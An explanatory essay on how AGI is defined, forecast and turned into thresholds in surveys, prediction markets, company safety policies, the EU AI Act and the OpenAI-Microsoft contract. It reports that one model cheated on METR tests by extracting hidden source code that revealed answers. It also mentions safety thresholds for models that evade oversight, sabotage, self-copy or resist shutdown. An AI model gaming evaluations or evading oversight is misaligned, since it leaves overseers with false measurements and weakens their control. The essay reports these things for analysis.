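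Horizons also depend on the domain. METR's main figures come from software tasks, but in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) it estimated horizons for other kinds of work. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing about as fast. Self-driving cars were improving more slowly.

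A time scale lets us express such unevenness as a delay. A horizon 40 times shorter is about 5.3 doublings behind, and one 100 times shorter is about 6.6 doublings behind. If both kinds of task improved at the current software rate, computer use would be 19 to 24 months behind. This estimate is rough, because the gap comes from 2025 models and computer use has improved a great deal since. But when progress is fast, a large difference in ability can correspond to a short delay. If one ability improves more slowly than another, as driving did, the delay keeps growing.

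The measurements are becoming less reliable. In January, METR (2026) noted that its tasks included relatively few that the latest models could not do. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) found that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts at cheating. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are partly estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge that such progress has become harder to measure. The trend is strong evidence of rapid progress in software, but a week-long horizon on software tasks does little to show that a model can do a week of any other kind of work.

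### When unevenness counts against generality

People are uneven too. A brilliant surgeon may be unable to cook, but we wouldn't call the surgeon's intelligence narrow, because the surgeon could learn. Similarly, if a model could learn a missing skill with reasonable practice, the lack of that skill limits only its present breadth. A weakness in learning or memory is more serious because it prevents the model from fixing its other weaknesses. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories therefore counted against its generality much more than a low score for hearing would have.

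Which tasks a model fails also matters. A model that fails as tasks get harder can still be general at a modest level, as in Hernández-Orallo's measure. Solving research problems in one field while failing simple tasks in another is better evidence of specialization, provided that "simple" doesn't just mean easy for people.

How a model overcomes a weakness is also informative. Astra scored more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1 percent on AutomationBench, but OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for professional environments, so this improvement could have happened even if every skill needed its own training. The specialist view would be much harder to defend if models improved just as much in fields that developers had ignored.

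ARC-AGI-3 can no longer provide much of this evidence, because the best models already score close to the maximum. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Scores on its first day will be more informative than scores six months later, because nobody will have trained models for it yet. Models that do well at that point will have shown some of the generality the test is meant to measure. If scores instead start near zero and climb quickly, that would suggest developers had once again fixed one weakness at a time.

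## What AGI timelines predict

Because current models are so uneven, the date on which AI becomes "general" depends heavily on which abilities a forecaster requires. Some forecasters don't specify any. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Benaich scores his own predictions every year, and when one has several conditions, he judges it on all of them. He can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" until he decides what the conditions are. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 raised a similar problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term precisely before estimating the forecast's chance of coming true, which it put at about 6 percent.

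### The Metaculus questions

In two well-known AGI questions, Metaculus asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Each question's written resolution criteria require a single system to pass four tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
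| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% on every subject in MMLU, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, counting one answer per problem |
| Games or robotics | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |

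In a Turing test, judges hold conversations and try to tell the machine from the humans. In the adversarial version, they ask questions designed to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they understand the situation, such as "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long."

Metaculus also requires the system to be "unified". It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on a test question or name the objects it sees while playing the game. This is meant to exclude a bundle of specialized programs assembled to pass the four tests. But a single network fine-tuned on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game might well count as unified even if it could learn nothing else. Drexler's collection of AI services might not qualify even if customers could use it for almost any task. The requirement therefore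 covers one sense of generality, that a single system has all the abilities, but not whether the system can acquire new ones.

In October 2026, Metaculus listed a median date of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. By December, its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave 15 April 2030 for the general system.

Traders on Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, have forecast the same event under the same criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows an expected date in 2036, about six years later than the Metaculus date. Much of that gap could arise because Manifold reports a mean and Metaculus a median. If 2028, 2030 and 2050 were equally likely, for example, the median would be 2030 and the mean would be 2036.

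### Why the weaker question is still open

Forecasters on Metaculus once expected a weakly general system by 18 October 2025, according to Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* One Manifold trader bet against it because of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick argued in February 2026 that AI had met three of Metaculus's four criteria and that only the Atari game remained. But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, and Metaculus requires one system to meet all four criteria. A newer model could presumably match all three results, though its developer might struggle to show, as Metaculus also requires, that training data drawn from much of the internet contains fewer than ten SAT exams.

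AI may now be able to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* too. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that it could learn the game's rules, but weaker evidence that it could finish it, because the game runs in real time.

The question closes only when somebody demonstrates a qualifying system or its developers confidently and credibly state that it meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it (Metaculus, 2023). Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" did not qualify as such a statement because it did not mention these tests. AI companies have little commercial reason to test their systems on an old Atari game under Metaculus's conditions, so the question could stay open for some time after a system has the necessary abilities.

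The answer could be a date in the past, because Metaculus will use the day someone first publicly described the winning system, even if the judges reach their verdict later. The range around the October median began on 23 September 2026, which suggests that some forecasters thought a qualifying system might already exist, although others may not have updated their forecasts.

The "general" question depends mostly on different abilities. Leading models probably already do well enough on the knowledge and programming tests, so the adversarial conversation and the model car remain. A system that passed all four tests could still fall short of what many people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market with very few traders, implies a 76 percent chance that its author won't feel comfortable calling such a system AGI. The author worries that a rigid model that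 can't develop new capabilities for itself might qualify.

### How wording moves the date

Surveys show how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. One group forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Another group forecast when "full automation of labor" would occur, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

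The pooled forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The 69-year gap is therefore hard to explain by any difference between the two events.

Grace and her colleagues don't know why people asked about occupations answered differently from people asked about tasks. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that some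 respondents might have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or might have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents received a list of years and gave a probability for each, while the others received probabilities and gave the years. For the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight, so the 2047 date depends partly on that choice.

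Respondents also put a 50 percent chance on AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, which is three years later than their date for machines that can do every task. The two answers could be consistent if respondents thought only of tasks that human workers already manage, but they make it harder to treat 2047 as a considered view about every task. The mathematics forecast was also far too late. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, three years after the survey, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*.

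The final version of Grace and colleagues' survey appeared in October 2025, and people still cite its forecast dates as recent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses 2047 as the estimate from the latest large survey of experts, but the respondents answered before most of today's AI systems existed.

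The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a newer panel, collected in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

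These dates assume that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. On that assumption, the chance of AGI was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. For someone who held all the median views, the overall chance would reach 50 percent when the conditional chance reached 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8), which would be around 2057.

Predicting what a panel will say also differs from predicting what will happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes an earlier question that asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. But a forecaster could be certain both that 23 percent of the panel would choose that description and that progress would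 not be rapid.

The panel's AGI dates may be too late. On a difficult programming benchmark, the median expert expected AI to score 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the benchmark's questions soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. This is strong evidence that the panel underestimates benchmark scores, but weaker evidence about a target that includes every office job, because scores can rise quickly while AI still cannot do some part of each job.

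### When several abilities must arrive

Most definitions of AGI require several abilities at once, so a forecaster needs a view about how their arrival dates are related. Suppose AGI requires four abilities, and each has a 50 percent chance of arriving by a given year. If they are independent, the chance of having all four is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

If the abilities always arrive together, the chance of AGI is 50 percent. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of each ability and still give probabilities of AGI that differ by a factor of eight.

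The abilities could also be partly linked. Suppose each of four abilities has a 50 percent chance of arriving by a given date. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that they all depend on one breakthrough and arrive together, and a 50 percent chance that they are independent. The chance that all four arrive by that date is then half of 50 percent plus half of 6.25 percent, or about 28 percent.

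| Abilities required | Independent | Half and half | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 28% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 25% | 50% |

Adding six more abilities to the definition of AGI doesn't change the forecast if abilities always arrive together. If they arrive independently, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by a given date, each addition halves the chance of meeting the definition by then.

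The same point holds for dates. Suppose the chance that an ability has arrived after *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/5)

so each one has a 50 percent chance of arriving within five years. If the four are independent, there is a 50 percent chance that at least one will arrive within about 15 months, but it takes about 13 years for the chance of having all four to reach 50 percent. A loose definition of AGI and a strict one then have medians 12 years apart. If the four abilities arrive together, both medians are five years. The more abilities move together, the less the definition matters.

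Abilities that AI already has don't lower the chance that it will have all the required ones. If AI is almost certain to pass the knowledge and programming tests, only two of the four abilities required by the Metaculus "general" question are still uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every non-physical occupation, so its forecast date depends much more on whether abilities arrive separately.

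The strong correlations among benchmark scores support a joint chance well above 6.25 percent, but they aren't enough to calculate it. They compare models with one another, while the joint chance depends on how much the early arrival of one ability would lead a forecaster to expect the others early too. The arrival dates of two abilities can also be closely linked but far apart. If robots always matched human hands exactly ten years after AI matched human office work, including hands in the definition of AGI would move its arrival back by a decade.

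For written work, the evidence suggests that AI abilities improve together. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI was improving across many tasks at once, with little sign of it suddenly mastering narrow groups of tasks. If the trend continues, by 2030 models will complete most of these tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97 percent of the time. The researchers chose tasks that language models could attempt, so the results don't show whether a robot that can build a model car will arrive at about the same time.

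### Forecasting automated AI research

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and name a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, says a "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the authors now think such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down.

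In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

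They then made several projections. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue, gave a date in the second half of 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Several of these methods extend the same few months of unusually fast progress, so their similar dates are weaker support than independent estimates would be. They also say their analysis of why the earlier model failed is highly preliminary.

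The AI Futures Project has changed its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. These changes are easier to interpret than most revisions to AGI timelines because the group keeps its milestones fixed and explains what evidence led it to change the dates.

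A narrower milestone can still be hard to observe. No company will have to choose between firing all its researchers and giving up AI, so outsiders would have to guess which it would prefer. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll, which would at least be measurable. Test results are also hard to relate to the milestone. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that they did not know what time horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

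### Whether research ability brings the rest

The AI Futures Project also forecasts a much broader milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", which must beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that such a system will arrive before 2028. This milestone again raises the problem of defining generality, including how many exceptions "virtually" allows.

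This forecast of broad AI requires AI to automate AI research first and then gain the remaining abilities quickly. If the first step had a 70 percent chance, and the second had a 70 percent chance given the first, the chance of both would be 49 percent. If the second had only a 20 percent chance, the chance of both would be 14 percent. People who agree on how likely automated research is can therefore disagree sharply on how likely broad AI is.

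Kokotajlo defends the second part in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He thinks that once AI has automated research, progress will probably accelerate a lot, and present weaknesses, such as needing enormous amounts of data, will "melt away relatively quickly". This argument does not require skills to transfer from AI research to law or accounting, because an automated researcher that knew little about law could still design a system that learned it well. A specialist in building AI systems could therefore produce broad AI.

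Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the acceleration would go far enough. In the same discussion, he put the chance at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether better AI researchers could keep making large gains with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. The transfer experiments partly support Erdil's doubts, because models often improved little in domains neglected in pretraining unless they were trained on those domains directly. But those experiments used existing training methods, and Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to invent better ones.

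Even full automation of AI research might not transform the economy at once. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 18 forecasters because experts disagreed about this. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He previously forecast later dates, though not always for the same thing. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from when Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI, the participants estimated when AI would be able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs, one version of transformative AI. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil said his forecast of several decades was for "literally everything" that people can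 do remotely. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, who was somewhat more optimistic, asked whether that meant everything or most things.

The tenfold gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's answers cannot come from the definition, because they were answering the same question. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI but not all of it. The gap also doesn't seem to come from different expectations about tests. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as good at predicting AI progress in 2025 as those who expected it later. It says Eli Lifland and Erdil differ over what higher benchmark scores would lead to.

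Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He could therefore expect a "weakly general" system by then and full automation 13 years later, so his date for AGI depends on which of the two the term means. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so his date might be much the same under either definition.

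## What capability thresholds measure

On the day Brockman welcomed the AGI era, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) made the much more definite claim that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had defined that level more than a year earlier, along with what the company would have to do when a model reached it.

A capability threshold, such as the Critical level, is a level of ability at which a company policy or a law requires extra safeguards. People who set thresholds have to act when a model crosses one, so they need to define them more precisely than a forecaster needs to define "AGI".

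### Company safety policies

The table shortens the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI has two levels, "High" for models that make existing dangers considerably worse and "Critical" for models that create a new kind of danger. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

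| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | No threshold | Replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, High | Help a novice create a known threat | Automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Help each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would |
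| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a biological threat without human help | Find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
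| Google | Give groups with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale | Give enough help with major attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale | "Fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, or substantially accelerate AI progress |

Anthropic has a further threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

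A company can apply the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks without deciding whether a model is general. A program that could only break into computers would still be Critical under OpenAI's policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, most of which also set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities.

Some thresholds concern how an AI might escape control. Google watches for models that can get around basic oversight and use what they learn about their own situation. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage. A coding agent inside an AI company might meet both descriptions even if it could do little besides write code.

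Separate thresholds also let a company place one model at different levels in different fields. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity. In biology, it scored 48 percent on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, above OpenAI's warning line of 36 percent, which is the 80th-percentile score among twelve experts with PhDs. But it fell short of all four of OpenAI's current indicators for Critical capability, scoring 0.40, for example, on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, where the indicator is 0.60. In AI research, it solved 78 percent of a set of debugging problems from OpenAI's own experiments, which was below the company's indicator for High.

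Domain thresholds still leave room for judgement. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. It broke in after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also defeated the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

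Whether Astra is Critical therefore depends partly on what counts as "many" and "hardened". Four weeks before the release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. People who disagree about Astra's level can at least test it on more hardened systems.

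### Why automated AI research is different

Companies fear automated AI research mainly for the effect it would have on every other ability, though it too looks like a single domain because it is one kind of job. Anthropic warns that automating this job might speed up AI so much that all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. Google calls such abilities a "cross-cutting risk factor".

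Each of the three companies includes in its thresholds a test of whether AI can do researchers' work. Anthropic's test is whether its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. Because this test is about a specific job, it doesn't require a measure of general intelligence.

The companies also have a test of whether AI progress has accelerated, and here generality returns. Anthropic's version is whether progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" has doubled its pace, plausibly because of automation. By doubling, it means achieving two years' normal progress in one. Suppose developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, which together is worth a 9-fold increase in computing power. At double the pace, a year would bring a gain of

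9 × 9 = 81

times, rather than 18. But this calculation measures what goes into AI. To measure what comes out, somebody has to combine coding, mathematics, vision and everything else into one total, as single-scale indices like Epoch AI's do, and the result depends on which tests they include.

Anthropic has rewritten this test twice since introducing it in February 2026. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the progress of AI, rather than the productivity of researchers. In July it addressed a case in which progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5, but help from AI keeps it at 10. AI has then doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend gives no reason to expect runaway acceleration. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

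Measuring general progress is only part of this difficulty. Even with a perfect measure, Anthropic would have to work out how much of a speed-up was due to AI and how much to extra staff or chips. The problem is becoming urgent, because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. This suggests that the company may be near its own threshold, though Anthropic compares its pace with the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI.

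### The EU AI Act

Company safety policies have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Unlike most of the companies' thresholds, the EU's AI Act explicitly uses generality as a criterion. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Open Future, 2025). Companies that offer such a model have extra duties, including publishing a summary of its training data.

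The law sets no test for "significant generality", and the phrase remains undefined in the guidance that followed, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out. Instead, the Commission uses two things that are easier to check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if

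- its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and
- it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission justifies the second condition by saying that these kinds of output are flexible enough for many different tasks. This is convincing for language, which Agüera y Arcas also regards as a route to broad ability, but less so for a model that only makes pictures, however varied.

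The compute line is somewhat arbitrary. An earlier draft put it at 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final figure, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Act itself also mentions a different marker, a size of at least one billion parameters, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. A common rule of thumb connects the two:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

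By this rule, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, a very large amount of text for a model of that size.

Two invented models show how the test can go wrong in either direction.

| | Speech transcriber | Small assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
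| Generates language? | Yes | Yes |
| Passes the Commission's test? | Yes | No |
| What it can do | Write down what people say | Answer questions, translate, summarize and write simple programs |
| General-purpose under the Act? | No | Probably |

The guidelines include a case like the transcriber. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes their conclusion that a model above the compute line "is not actually a general-purpose AI model" if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. The European Commission also says a model below the line may qualify if it is general enough. In both cases, officials have to return to the undefined phrase that the line was supposed to replace.

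The test is still useful, because a developer can estimate training compute before anyone tests the model, and most models are not close to the threshold. The Act also requires only breadth, not human-level ability, so officials can apply it to a mediocre chatbot without taking a position on AGI. The threshold may become less reliable as training methods improve, because developers will be able to build broad models with less compute.

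A higher threshold applies to models that could cause harm across the European market. The law presumes that a general-purpose model carries this "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or expecting to reach it. The Commission can also designate other general-purpose models using separate criteria (European Commission, 2025).

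The higher threshold covers even dangers that no one has listed, as long as more training compute tends to bring more dangerous abilities. But it applies only to general-purpose models. A system that only designed proteins would not have these duties, even if it used more compute than a chatbot and was more useful for making a weapon.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI itself a threshold, which neither the companies' safety policies nor EU law does. Willison explains that under the original clause in their contract, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

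The later profit target of about $100 billion was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive, according to documents that The Information described. The figure thus came from what OpenAI owed its investors rather than from a theory of intelligence. People could still dispute whether OpenAI had met the target, because the reported test was whether its systems had the *ability* to generate the profits.

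In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI introduced an expert panel to confirm whether OpenAI had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). If the panel confirmed it, OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. But the companies also made the verdict matter less, because the research rights would end after 2030 in any case and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided. Like the EU, the companies also used compute as a stand-in for generality. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration that AGI had been reached, its models would be subject to compute limits.

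In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later, they replaced the remaining AGI conditions with fixed dates and a limit on OpenAI's total payments. Microsoft said the change was meant to give both companies more certainty.

A fixed date works in this contract because the companies only needed to settle who would pay what, and for how long. It would be a poor substitute for a safety threshold, since someone might develop a dangerous model well before the date.

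### Dangers that nobody listed

A threshold for a particular domain protects people only if somebody has thought to include that domain, and companies have made different choices. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI took its strongest precautions over Astra. Google has an exploratory threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion but now handles it outside the framework, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's reasons "entirely unpersuasive" and noted that the old Critical level had covered a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their usual beliefs or interests.

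OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that evaluators can measure the relevant ability. That requirement keeps the thresholds testable, but it can exclude a serious danger because nobody has invented a good test for it. OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers that need more research, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

A general indicator, such as training compute or an average benchmark score, could warn of dangers on neither list, but how well it does so depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. Suppose 10 models out of 100 have a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test, and a regulator examines the 10 models with the highest general scores. If the dangerous ability rises with the general score, the regulator examines all 10 dangerous models. If the two are unrelated, the regulator examines only one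 of them on average.

The strong correlations between benchmark scores suggest that, in language models, general intelligence is closer to one thing than to many separate competences. But Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was very uneven. Astra solved 99 percent of a set of software-analysis challenges, with up to four attempts at each, compared with 69 percent for Sol. On a test of predicting whether altered viruses would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol scored 0.529. Astra did better on some other biology tasks, including reproducing published biological AI models. Even so, a regulator who saw only the jump in cybersecurity could easily have overestimated the change in biology.

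Companies can use a general indicator to decide when to test and domain thresholds to decide how to respond to the results. Google already does something similar when it updates a model, using general benchmarks, among other things, to judge whether the model has improved enough to need another full check for dangerous abilities. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, partly because they might miss new risks, and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. A rise in general scores can show when to look for new dangers, but not whether a company should strengthen its controls on biology or on hacking.
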